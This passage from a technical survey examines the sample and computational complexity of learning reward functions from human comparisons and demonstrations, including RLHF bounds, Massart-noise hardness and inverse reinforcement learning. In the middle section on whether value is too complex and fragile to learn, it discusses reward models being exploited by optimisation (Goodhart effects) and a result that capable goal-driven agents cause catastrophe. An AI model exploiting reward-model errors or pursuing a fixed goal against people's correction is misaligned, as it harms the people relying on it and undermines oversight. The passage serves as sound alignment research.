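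*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses this case under the Bradley–Terry model. The usual fitting method picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable, and the paper shows that this method's error is at most a constant times √((d + ln(1/δ))/n).

The square root comes from averaging. The average of *m* noisy measurements has an error proportional to 1/√*m*. Spreading *n* comparisons over *d* unknown weights gives roughly *n*/*d* measurements of each, so the error is about √(*d*/*n*). Keeping the same error with twice as many features takes twice as many comparisons, and halving the error takes four times as many.

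The tea and coffee example shows roughly how large the constant is. When the two drinks are nearly equal, its 400 comparisons give a standard error of 0.1 in the reward difference. With 1,000 features, the same precision takes about 400,000 comparisons.

Knowing in advance that only a few features matter also reduces the data needed. Someone choosing a smartphone, for example, may care about price, the camera and the design of the interface, but hardly at all about where the factory is. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, assume that only *k* of the *d* features matter, but not that the learner knows which. With *n* comparisons, the best achievable squared error then falls from the order of *d*/*n* to the order of (*k*/*n*) ln(*d*/*k*). If 20 of 4,000 features matter, reaching the same error takes about 38 times fewer comparisons,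 ignoring constant factors. The method that achieves this rate tries every possible set of *k* features, so it suits a learner with unlimited computation. A faster method comes close to the same rate if the data meet an extra condition.

### Why lopsided comparisons teach little

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a learner estimates the reward gap between two options from how often people choose the worse one. This works badly when the gap is large. People choose the worse option about once in 22,000 comparisons at a gap of 10, and about once in 60,000 at a gap of 11, so a thousand comparisons will probably contain no such choice in either case. Measuring a gap of 10 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 2.2 million comparisons, compared with about 400 for a gap near zero.

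This matters when the learner has to rank good options that it has compared only with bad ones, though not when it only has to know which of the two options is better. Suppose two replies are worth 10 and 11, and a clumsy draft is worth 0. If people compare each reply with the draft 100,000 times, the draft should win about 4.5 times against the first reply and 1.7 times against the second, which is too close to rank the replies reliably. If people compare the two replies directly, the better one wins a majority of 25 comparisons more than 99% of the time.

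The same problem affects methods that train an assistant while people judge its replies. Some of these methods compare a reply from the assistant with one from the base model, the model before this training. As the assistant improves, it wins nearly every comparison, and the results no longer show how to improve it further. For all earlier methods of this type, the number of comparisons guaranteed to be enough grew exponentially with R_max, the range of the rewards, and some researchers suspected that this was unavoidable.

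Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, prove that it is avoidable. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, works in about R_max stages. During a stage the assistant competes with a fixed opponent, and the assistant that emerges becomes the opponent for the next stage. Against a poor opponent, one stage is enough to raise the reward by a constant amount. After enough stages the opponent is good enough for win rates to be informative about the best replies. The total number of comparisons is of the order of

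d × R_max⁷ × ln(|R|/δ) / ε²

up to logarithmic factors, where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and ε is the allowed shortfall in reward. The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, that the probability of each preference is linear in *d* known features, and that the best policy (the best rule for choosing replies) is not too far from the base model.

At a range of 10, the seventh power is ten million, while e¹⁰ is about 22,000. If constants are equal, the new bound is smaller than e^R_max only for ranges above about 21. In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the gains were small. SE-POPO won 73.3% of test comparisons, against 72.4% for a method that does not explore deliberately and 73.0% for an earlier one that does.

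A separate experiment in the same paper tests the choice of opponent more directly. When both replies came from the current assistant, the assistant's win rate against the base model rose from 87.0% to 91.2% between the second and third rounds of training. When one reply came from the base model, it rose only from 86.8% to 89.4%. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) also avoids the exponential, by directing comparisons at the uncertain reward differences most relevant to improving the policy. Its proof covers only a fixed set of options, with no prompts.

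A system can learn a reward function without people judging everything it tries. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, keep a set of all the reward functions that fit people's answers so far, and ask a person about a new attempt only when functions in that set reward it differently. The number of questions then depends on the complexity of the reward functions and the accuracy required, not on how many practice attempts the system needs.

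### Learning from demonstrations

Demonstrations are harder to use because the learner also has to know where actions lead. The commuter's walk along the river can be evidence that they like the bakery only if the learner knows the path ends there.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in the worst case a learner needs a number of observations of at least the order of

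(H³SA / ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in the task, ε the allowed error in the rewards (which lie between −1 and 1), and δ the allowed chance of failure. For each observation, the learner picks a state, an action and a step, then sees where the action leads and what the expert would do in that state. For a commute with 100 places, 4 actions and 10 steps, the formula gives about 4 billion observations, up to a constant factor, for an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence. Metelli and colleagues show that sampling every combination of state, action and step equally often achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors.

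The number is so large partly because many rewards explain the same behaviour, and the learner has to recover the whole set of them. Every reward in the true set must be within ε of one in the learner's set, and vice versa. Much of the data goes into learning the environment, because each action may lead to any of S states with unknown probabilities. The learner only needs to know one thing about the expert, which is what actions the expert ever takes.

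Any dependence on the number of states is a serious problem outside small examples. The blog post *The sample complexity of computational inverse problems* points out that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a situation. Thirty yes-or-no variables give more than a billion states.

In 2024, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli proved in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that even when rewards and transitions depend on a modest number of known features, a learner still needs at least on the order of S observations of the expert to recover the whole compatible set. They therefore relaxed the goal. For each reward, they measure how much the expert would lose compared with the best possible behaviour, rather than asking whether the expert's behaviour is exactly optimal.

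Their example is a person who values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and a vegetable soup at −1, and so always eats the muffin. A reward function that swaps the values of the muffin and the cake is nearly right, since eating the muffin under it loses only 0.01. One that gives the soup 1 and the other two −1 is badly wrong, since eating the muffin then loses 2. The older definition rejects both because neither makes the muffin the best choice.

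With the relaxed goal, the algorithm CATY-IRL can judge whether a proposed reward is compatible, and the amount of data it needs does not depend on the number of states if the feature assumption holds. But relaxing the goal does not make up for missing evidence. Watching someone who always eats the muffin doesn't show how much they like the cake or the soup. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup therefore also has a loss of only 0.01, even though it gets the soup completely wrong.

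### The alignment dimension

A chat assistant faces a practically unlimited number of prompts, so a finite list of candidates or a count of states doesn't describe its problem well. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, August 2026) works out exactly which classes of reward functions a learner can handle with finite data in a simplified version of this problem.

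In their version, every reply is either acceptable or unacceptable, and the true reward function belongs to a known class. They make an assumption about coverage, which is how likely a base model is to produce the responses a good policy would. For each prompt, the base model must produce an acceptable reply with probability at least γ. Each training prompt comes with *k* replies from the base model, all correctly labeled. Given a new prompt and *k* new replies, the learner has to pick an acceptable one.

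The alignment dimension of the class is the largest number *d* of independent pairs of replies, where both replies in a pair answer the same prompt. The pairs are independent if, for each of the 2ᵈ ways to choose one reply from every pair, the class contains a reward function that accepts all the chosen replies and rejects all the others. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the class is learnable if and only if its alignment dimension is finite.

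A class with dimension *d* must contain at least 2ᵈ functions, so if values can be described in a million bits, the class of possible descriptions has a dimension of at most one million. It may be far lower. For example, suppose there are infinitely many questions, each with two possible replies, a plain answer and a joke. The plain answer is always acceptable, while the joke is acceptable for some questions and not others, with no pattern. No learner could work out from finite data which jokes are acceptable. But the alignment dimension is zero, because no function in the class accepts a joke and rejects the plain answer to the same question. The learner picks the plain answer whenever it is available. If a large sample of the base model's replies contains only the joke, the joke is almost certainly acceptable, because otherwise the sample would have included an acceptable reply.

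The usual procedure, which first fits a reward function to the data, can fail on this example. The learner may conclude that jokes are acceptable for every question it has not seen, and then choose a joke for a question where jokes are unacceptable. Every method that fixes a reward function marking replies as acceptable or not before seeing the available replies fails on another example in the paper. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether rewards with more than two values would avoid this failure.

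Their own method learns to compare two replies, then holds a tournament among the *k* candidates. If the learner correctly judges every pair of one acceptable and one unacceptable reply, each acceptable reply beats all the unacceptable ones, so an unacceptable reply never comes first. The method needs on the order of (k²/ε) × (d + log(1/δ)) training prompts, ignoring logarithmic factors, and *k* must be at least ln(2/ε)/γ.

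For a dimension of 100, an error of 1% and 99% confidence, this is about 1.3 million prompts if half of the base model's replies are acceptable. It is about 118 million if only one in twenty is, so a better base model can save a lot of labelling. The theorem assumes unlimited running time and error-free labels, so it describes favourable conditions. It also assumes a single standard of what is acceptable. A later section considers disagreement between people.

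### Is value too complex and fragile to learn?

A traditional argument for the difficulty of alignment is that human value is complex, meaning that a correct description of it would be very long, and fragile, meaning that even a small error in that description would lead to a future worth almost nothing. In the usual examples, someone describes a good future but forgets something. If they forget that people get bored, the result may be one pleasant moment repeated forever. If they forget consciousness, the future may be full of activity that nobody experiences.

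The million-bit example suggests that complexity alone is not a decisive obstacle, because the number of labels needed grows only in proportion to the length of the description. Fragility is more worrying because the same bound allows a 1% error.

The researcher Katja Grace doubts both parts of the argument. She expects learned values to be closer to the truth than written ones, and she compares them to pictures of faces. A person who describes a face by hand may leave out the nostrils, while a model that has learned from many pictures produces something much closer to a face. The usual illustrations also leave out a component of value, and they assume that an AI takes over suddenly and keeps its values for good. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can keep correcting them, and the outcome depends on whether correction keeps up. Grace notes that corporations and political processes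 already pursue aims that differ from most people's, and that law and social pressure partly restrain them.

One weakness of the comparison with faces is that a 1% error is an average over the training data, while a system that searches for the highest score may end up precisely where the errors are. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A model produces three replies with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and a learned reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The learned reward ranks the two common replies correctly, so it looks good on typical output, but it gives its highest score to the rare reply, which has the lowest quality. Sampling one reply from the model gives an average quality of 0.74, while maximising the learned reward gives 0.4. If the system picks the highest-scoring of ten sampled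 replies, it gets the worst one 18% of the time, and with a hundred samples it does so 87% of the time.

More data of the same kind may not help. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four options in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for every number of comparisons above one. This happens because the data barely cover some options. If an option appears in only one comparison and wins by luck, the fitting method gives it as high a reward as the model allows. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by scoring each policy at the lowest value consistent with the data. The loss of the policy that scores highest then shrinks roughly as √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons, provided that the data cover the features of the best policy well.

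Developers commonly get a similar effect by penalising the assistant for moving away from the base model. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that with such a penalty, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the learner can safely use its fitted reward as it is. The number of comparisons needed then grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε². This works because the best policy under the penalty can change the probability of any reply by at most a factor of e^η, where a larger η means a weaker penalty. A reply that the base model almost never gives therefore stays rare. The guarantee applies to reward minus the penalty, so it does not cover a system that has to go far beyond what its base model would do.

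The harm from stronger optimisation also depends on how the errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results in which, as very large errors become more common relative to very large true values, further optimisation first stops helping and then makes things worse. A 1% error rate doesn't measure how common very large errors are, because it counts all errors regardless of size.

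*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalises the worry about fragility. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes causes a catastrophe unless its reward function contains a prohibitively large amount of information about what people want. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between what an agent that knows nothing would achieve and what a highly capable agent maximising an arbitrary reward would achieve. The first agent is useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. The second rearranges the world to suit its reward, and most arrangements of the world are worth little to people.

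A message of *k* bits can multiply the chance of success by at most 2ᵏ. If an arbitrary goal has a probability of 2^(−1,000,000) of leading to an acceptable future, a designer has to supply nearly a million bits to make an acceptable future likely. Judged by the earlier example, supplying a million bits is feasible. Whether the real requirement is too large to meet depends on how rare acceptable futures are among those a capable agent could bring about, and nobody knows how to measure that.

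Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. Grace's view could still be right, because the catastrophe result applies to an extremely capable agent pursuing a fixed goal, and Grace is counting on people to correct the goal before any system is that capable.

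## When is it computationally hard to fit a reward to human comparisons?

The sample counts in the previous section are for a learner that can test every candidate reward function against the data. The way people make mistakes largely determines how close a fast algorithm can come to the same result.

### From comparisons to a halfspace

Suppose an annotator compares replies from a chat assistant and cares about two features, the number of factual mistakes and a score for clarity. Each mistake lowers the reward by 2 and each point of clarity raises it by 1, so the weights are *w* = (−2, 1). Reply A has one mistake and a clarity score of 6, so its reward is 4. Reply B has two mistakes and a clarity score of 7, so its reward is 3, and the annotator prefers A.

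If φ(A) stands for the list of A's features, the difference in reward is

r(A) − r(B) = w·φ(A) − w·φ(B) = w·(φ(A) − φ(B))

Here φ(A) − φ(B) is (−1, −1), and its weighted sum is 2 − 1 = 1, which is positive, so A has the higher reward. The learner therefore needs only the difference vector, *z*, and the annotator's choice. It looks for weights w that make w·z positive when the annotator chose the first reply and negative when the annotator chose the second.

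The points where w·z = 0 form a line with two features, a plane with three, and a hyperplane with more. A rule that labels each point by its side of the hyperplane is called a halfspace, or linear classifier. Learning a linear reward from comparisons is therefore the same problem as learning a halfspace, which researchers have studied since Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron algorithm of 1958. The hyperplane always passes through the origin, because swapping the two replies reverses both the difference vector and the verdict.

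*Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) sets up the training of chat assistants this way, with the unknown weights as a new last layer on a pretrained language model.

### Errors that keep the problem easy

If the annotator never errs, each comparison gives a linear inequality in the weights. The comparison above gives −w₁ − w₂ > 0. Linear programming takes polynomial time to find weights that satisfy all the inequalities.

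With Bradley–Terry errors, some of the inequalities are wrong, and usually no weights satisfy them all. The learner picks the weights *w* that make the observed choices most probable. If *z* is the chosen reply's features minus the rejected reply's, each comparison adds log(1 + exp(−*w*·*z*)) to the quantity the learner minimises. These terms are convex, or bowl-shaped, so their sum is too, and an algorithm that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck above the lowest point. Li and colleagues put the running time for *T* comparisons on the order of *T* log *T*, and give a variant that reads the data once and takes time proportional to *T*.

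Avrim Blum and colleagues showed in the 1990s that fast algorithms also exist when every comparison has the same chance of error. In both cases the learner knows in advance how the errors relate to the reward.

### Errors that vary from pair to pair

Real annotators may fit neither pattern. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) lists difficulty, ambiguity and random factors as sources of label errors, all of which can vary from item to item. The Massart model allows for this variation by giving each pair its own error rate, which is unknown to the learner and can take any value up to a bound η below one half.

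Equivalently, each label is assigned at random to an adversary with probability η, and the adversary may answer truthfully or not. *Classification Under Misspecification* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2020) gives crowdsourcing as a natural example, where an agency distributes the labelling at random among workers, some of whom are untrustworthy.

Bradley–Terry errors meet the definition of Massart noise if the two replies' rewards are never too close. For example, a gap of at least 0.85 keeps the error rate below 30%. Unlike Bradley–Terry errors, Massart errors can be concentrated on any pairs, including those where one reply is far better.

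Imagine an annotator with the weights above who judges three types of pair:

| Share of pairs | How the two replies differ | What the annotator does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | One long technical report has 100 more mistakes than the other | Picks the worse report 30% of the time, being unable to check it |
| 35% | One short reply is 3 points clearer | Always picks the clearer reply |
| 60% | One short reply has 1 more mistake but is 1 point clearer | Always picks the more accurate reply |

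The true weights disagree with 30% of the labels on 5% of the pairs, or 1.5% of all labels. No rule can do better, because the true weights match the annotator's more frequent answer on every pair.

The usual Bradley–Terry fit does far worse. Even with unlimited data, it subtracts only about 0.012 for each mistake and adds about 0.25 for each point of clarity. The fitted reward therefore ranks the clearer, less accurate reply higher in the third row, and it gets 60% of all pairs wrong. This happens because, under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator who picks the worse report 30% of the time despite a difference of 100 mistakes must hardly care about mistakes. If the annotator made no errors on the long reports, the same method would get every pair right.

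The problem extends beyond the logistic formula. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, prove that for every decreasing convex loss there is a distribution on which minimising that loss leaves up to half of the predictions incorrect. Chen and colleagues found milder versions of the problem in experiments. In one, using two clusters of artificial data with different error rates, logistic regression learned a direction almost perpendicular to the true one. In another, using census data, extra label noise outside a target group made some standard algorithms less accurate on that group.

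This failure is specific to one family of methods. With two features, a learner can easily avoid it by trying a few thousand ratios of the weights and keeping the one that agrees with the most labels. But with 1,000 features and only ten possible values for each weight, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations to try.

There would be enough data. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) notes that about *d*/ε² comparisons are enough in principle to come within ε of the lowest possible error, where *d* is the number of features. For 1,000 features and an ε of 1%, that is about 10 million comparisons, up to a constant factor. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Nasser and Tiegel, 2022) cites a sharper formula from earlier work, which gives about 2.9 million if no comparison has more than a 30% chance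 of being mislabeled.

### What fast algorithms can guarantee

For about thirty years, nobody had a fast algorithm with any useful guarantee for Massart noise on arbitrary data. Even when each label had at most a 1% chance of being wrong, no known polynomial-time algorithm could guarantee an error of 49%. In 2019, Diakonikolas and colleagues published a polynomial-time algorithm whose error is at most η + ε.

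Their algorithm also minimises a convex loss, but it keeps the resulting predictions only in a region far from the fitted hyperplane, where they are wrong at most a fraction η + ε of the time. It then discards the pairs in that region, fits again on the rest, and repeats until few pairs remain. The output is a list of halfspaces, each for its own region, which need not correspond to any single reward function. Chen and colleagues later obtained the same guarantee with a single halfspace, and so with a single set of weights.

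For the annotator in the table, η is 30%, so the guarantee is an error of about 30%, although 1.5% is achievable. A rule that only just meets the guarantee would contradict the annotator's real preference on 28.5% to 31.5% of pairs.

Fast algorithms probably cannot do much better in the worst case. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) proves that if plain LWE is as hard as cryptographers believe, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error below some constant fraction of η. This holds for small constant η even when the best halfspace has an error close to zero and the learner may output any fast prediction rule, not just a halfspace.

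The proof converts LWE equations into labelled examples. The labels follow a halfspace with Massart noise if the equations hide a secret, and are almost unrelated to the features if the right-hand sides are random. A learner that beat the bound would predict well in the first case and badly in the second, so it could tell the two apart, which would break LWE. The labels are initially the sign of a polynomial in a modest number of variables. Giving every product of variables its own feature turns the polynomial into a weighted sum. Ten variables, with products of up to five factors, yield about 3,000 features.

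The unspecified constant leaves some room for improvement, which Nasser and Tiegel rule out for statistical-query algorithms, the ones that learn only from averages. They prove that these algorithms cannot efficiently guarantee an error below η, even when every pair has an error rate of either 0 or η and the vast majority of pairs have no errors. The annotator in the table has this pattern. All known algorithms for the problem are statistical-query algorithms, but noise-free parities show that other methods can sometimes succeed where these fail.

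Fitting a reward stops being computationally hard when errors are rare enough. With 1,000 features, a useful fit takes at least several thousand comparisons. If 0.01% of labels are wrong, a batch of 5,000 has a 61% chance of containing no errors, and linear programming works on an error-free batch. If 1.5% are wrong, that chance falls below one in 10³².

### Arbitrary errors

In the most pessimistic model, an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt, up to a fixed share of them, whereas under Massart noise they are picked at random. Amit Daniely showed in 2016, under an assumption about random logical formulas, that no polynomial-time learner can do noticeably better than random guessing against such an adversary in the worst case, even if some halfspace fits nearly all the labels.

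Errors of this sort can arise even without a malicious annotator, when the reward is not a weighted sum of the features. Someone may like a reply better if it is 100 words longer but usually not if it is 1,000 words longer. If length is the only feature, a positive weight gets most of the pairs that differ by 1,000 words wrong, and a negative weight gets most of the pairs that differ by 100 words wrong. The annotator has made no mistakes, but the error rate relative to the best halfspace is above one half on some pairs, which the Massart model forbids. The error model that applies therefore depends on the developer's choice of features as well as on the annotator.

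### Does the result apply to human annotators?

The Massart theorems show that, if LWE is hard, there are combinations of features and error patterns on which every fast learner fails. Applying the theorems to human annotators is an inference, because nobody has shown that real comparisons look like those combinations. There are several reasons to doubt that they do.

Developers can make noisy comparisons easier to fit by asking about the same pair more than once. If each answer has an independent error rate of at most 30%, a majority of 151 answers is wrong less than twice in a million. A batch of 5,000 pairs, which requires 755,000 answers, then has a better than 99% chance of containing no errors. If it contains none, linear programming can fit the reward's weights. The hardness theorems do not cover this method because their learner receives random examples and cannot ask again. Repetition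 fails if annotators share the same errors, for instance if they all believe the same plausible falsehood.

The difficulty also depends on the distribution of the features. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) gives a polynomial-time method that comes close to the true halfspace for a broad family of distributions, including the Gaussian. The method replaces the convex loss with a non-convex one that has no bad stationary points, so ordinary gradient descent is enough.

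Comparisons give halfspaces through the origin, which matters when features are Gaussian because a halfspace with a threshold can take quasi-polynomial time to learn, on the order of *d* to the power log(1/ε). A threshold would appear if people tended to favor whichever reply came first. According to *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026), the extra time is large only when one side of the hyperplane holds very few of the points, so a slight preference for the first reply should add little.

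A developer can test these assumptions. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (2025) gives a polynomial-time method for halfspaces through the origin that either rejects the data or returns a rule whose error is certified to be close to the best possible. It rarely rejects data that really have Gaussian features and Massart noise. The 2026 paper extends this to halfspaces with thresholds. Among other things, its method checks whether the features have the averages that a Gaussian would give them. Features taken from a language model may well fail this strict test, but a rejection would mean only that the guarantee does not apply, not that the problem is hard.

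Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, describe human choice as a halfspace with Massart noise, then test more specific models on data from an earlier experiment. Each of the 100 subjects made about 141 choices between a smaller sum immediately and ten dollars later. A logistic model fitted to a subject's first 100 choices mispredicted 7.5% of the rest, compared with 6.3% when the fit also used how long each choice took.

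The logistic pattern was therefore a serviceable approximation for these people. The experiment had only two features, amount and delay, so it could not have revealed a computational obstacle. Response times could also help under Massart noise, where the learner doesn't know the error rates. In the model that Echenique and colleagues use, evidence for each option accumulates until it reaches a limit, so choices between nearly equal options take longer and are wrong more often. A slow answer is therefore a sign of a high error rate.

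The failure of the usual fit is probably a more pressing concern for developers than the hardness theorem. It can happen with only a few features and an annotator who finds some important differences hard to check, and more data of the same kind does not fix it.

### Halfspaces with a margin

The problem also becomes easier if no comparison is too close. When the difference vectors z have length at most 1 and the weight vector w has length 1, the margin γ is the smallest value of |w·z| on any pair. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm, the Perspectron, that needs on the order of 1/(γ²ε²) comparisons, regardless of the number of features.

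The Perspectron adjusts the weights after each comparison, dividing the adjustment by |w·z| + γ so that pairs close to the current hyperplane count for more. This counteracts the effect in the table, where a few pairs with very large differences dominate the fit. For a margin of 0.1 and an ε of 5%, the formula gives 40,000 comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier method that produced a single halfspace needed about 80 million.

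This matches the best known figure for errors that are equally likely on every pair, so uneven errors no longer require extra data. But the error target is still η + ε. For an annotator like the one in the table, the guaranteed error is still about 30%, though reaching it takes fewer comparisons. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite the statistical-query bounds as strong evidence that fast algorithms of this type cannot reach the lower target. Known methods that handle arbitrary errors under a margin assumption take time or data exponential in 1/γ, 1/ε, or both.

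The paper also covers a person whose error rate on each pair is at most what a known curve, such as the Bradley–Terry curve, predicts. The algorithm then guarantees roughly the average error that the curve predicts. If the person is more reliable than the curve predicts, the guarantee still holds but does not improve.

### When a neural network learns the features

All of this assumes that the features are fixed, but developers often train the whole network on the comparisons, which changes the features along with the weights. The Bradley–Terry loss is then no longer convex in the trained parameters, so training is no longer guaranteed to reach the lowest point of the loss.

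In the worst case, fitting a reward is computationally hard even when people's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a reply has a reward of 2.2 if it contains an odd number of the features in a secret subset, and −2.2 otherwise. A small network with one hidden layer can represent this reward. If people compare these replies with a standard reply whose reward is 0, they choose the reply with the lower reward about 10% of the time. Their choices are then noisy parity labels, so any fast algorithm that predicted them well would solve the problem of learning parity with noise, which researchers believe is infeasible.

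*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far a reward model built from a deep network falls short of the best choice, given the amount of data and the shape of the network. The bound is tighter when people's preferences are clearly different from 50–50. It does not address whether training finds the best-fitting network in polynomial time.

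Pretraining may do much of the difficult computation before anyone collects a comparison. For example, a preference against condescending replies would be complicated to express in terms of words, but if a language model already has a feature that tracks condescension, the reward needs only a single weight on that feature. The problem is then close to the easy case with fixed features. How often this happens is an empirical question.

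### Comparing whole attempts at a task

In preference-based reinforcement learning, people compare two complete attempts at a task, such as two routes a robot took, and the system has to decide what to try next. Several algorithms needed few comparisons but were intractable even in tabular problems, where one can list every state and action. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) traces the intractability to two steps.

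These algorithms keep a set of all the policies that might still be the best. With 100 places and 4 possible actions in each, there are 4¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10⁶⁰. Some of the algorithms also search for the two policies whose comparison would be most informative. Dynamic programming, the standard shortcut for planning, works backwards from the last step and picks the best action at each one. It needs a total score that is the sum of the scores for each step, and uncertainty about a whole attempt is not a sum of this kind.

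Wu and Sun avoid both steps by adding random noise. Their algorithm fits a linear reward to the comparisons so far, then shifts its weights at random, by more in directions where the comparisons provide little information. The shifted reward still gives each step its own number, so dynamic programming can find the best policy for it. The noise sometimes makes an action with an uncertain reward look better than it is, so the new policy tries it. The algorithm then takes one attempt by the new policy and one by the previous policy, and asks a person which is better only if rewards drawn at random from its current estimate give different enough comparisons of the two.

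With Bradley–Terry errors and a finite number of actions, every step of the algorithm takes polynomial time. The algorithm can also lose less reward by asking more questions. Over a million rounds, ignoring other factors, its total loss is about 32,000 if it asks about 1,000 questions, and about 1,000 if it asks one in every round. No algorithm can improve on how these figures grow with the number of rounds.

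However, the other factors are enormous. In a tabular problem, *d* is the number of states times the number of actions, here 400, and the bound on the loss contains a term proportional to *d*^8.5, or about 10²². The algorithm may do far better in practice, but the bound is too large to be useful for a problem of this size. For nonlinear rewards, Wu and Sun have a second algorithm, which samples reward functions according to their probability given the data. Its guarantee assumes a subroutine that can do this sampling, which practitioners only approximate for neural networks.

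## Can demonstrations contain a value that no fast observer can extract?

A system that learns by watching demonstrations may never get answers to questions about the task, so it has to work out what the person wants from their behaviour alone. This takes polynomial time in small, fully known environments. A construction based on encryption shows that it can be infeasible in other environments, even when there is only one bit to learn.

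### Small, fully known environments

Suppose a commuter always turns left at a crossroads. If the commuter acts optimally, the place on the left must have at least as high a long-run value as the place on the right. A place's long-run value is a weighted sum of the rewards along the commuter's usual route from it. Each turn therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, like an error-free comparison between two replies, and linear programming finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities.

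Many rewards satisfy these inequalities, including the same reward everywhere, so the learner also needs a rule for choosing among them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed one in 2000 that favours rewards that are zero in most places and make the expert's actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, put this rule into a form that standard software can solve. They tested it on a 16-by-16 grid with five possible actions, which gives 2,560 inequalities. A desktop processor solved the problem in 1.65 seconds, and the best behaviour under the recovered reward matched the expert's in 94% of the squares.

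The learner in that test knew where every action leads and what the expert does in every square. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, drop both assumptions and still prove that polynomial time and data are enough, provided that the data cover the relevant states. They start from an explicit formula for the rewards that make the expert optimal. Leaving out the dependence on the time step, it is

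r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − A(s, a)

Here *V* can be any function of the state, and E[V(s′)] is its average over the states that may come next. *A* is zero for actions the expert takes and can be any nonnegative penalty for the others. The learner estimates where actions lead and which ones the expert takes, then puts those estimates into the formula, so it doesn't need to search. Where data are scarce, the algorithm lowers its estimate of the reward, much as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao do for comparisons. Zhao and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is "not much harder" than ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the reward is given.

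These running times are polynomial in the number of states. Lazzati and colleagues showed, and *Reward Compatibility* (2025) confirms, that data can become the limit before computation does if there are too many states to observe.

### Planning inside a loop

For larger tasks, most methods alternate between two steps. The first picks the reward function under which the expert's demonstrations score furthest above the learner's attempts. The second trains the learner to do as well as possible under that reward. The methods stop when the expert no longer scores much higher than the learner under any candidate reward.

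The second step is a full reinforcement learning problem that the method has to solve in every round. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that, in the worst case, the number of practice interactions this takes grows like A^T, where *A* is the number of actions and *T* the number of steps. For example, if a lock opens only after the right sequence of 20 turns, with four possible turns each time, a learner that starts every attempt from the beginning and gets no sign of progress has about a trillion sequences to try.

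The demonstrations provide the missing sign of progress because they show which states the expert passed through. The learner can start from the state the expert reached just before the last turn, where only four options remain. Once it knows the last turn, it moves back one state and learns the turn before that. This method, from Swamy and colleagues, needs on the order of T³A²/ε² interactions for each step, where ε is the allowed error. For the lock and an error of 0.1, the total is about 260 million interactions, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

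If the learner starts only from the expert's states, an early mistake can take it to states where it has never practised, so an average error of ε per step can reduce total reward over T steps by up to about εT². A practical version therefore mixes starts from the expert's states with ordinary starts. It learned simulated control tasks faster than standard methods. The approach also requires a way to put the learner into the expert's states, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible outside one.

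Another way to avoid the inner loop is to learn the long-run value of each action directly, then subtract the value of the next state to obtain the reward. Swamy and colleagues object that long-run values depend on where actions lead as well as on the reward, so the method has to learn the environment and then remove its effect. This can introduce errors, and demonstrations from different environments may not yield the same reward.

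In the lock example, only one family of methods needed exponential work, and using information already in the demonstrations avoided it. In the next example, the difficulty does not depend on the method.

### One bit behind encryption

In the post *IRL is hard*, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning for AI alignment, describes a student who watches a teacher for many episodes and then has to take the teacher's place. The teacher's reward function depends on a bit, α, which the student does not know. The teacher and the environment both run in polynomial time. If public-key encryption is secure, no polynomial-time student can learn the bit by watching.

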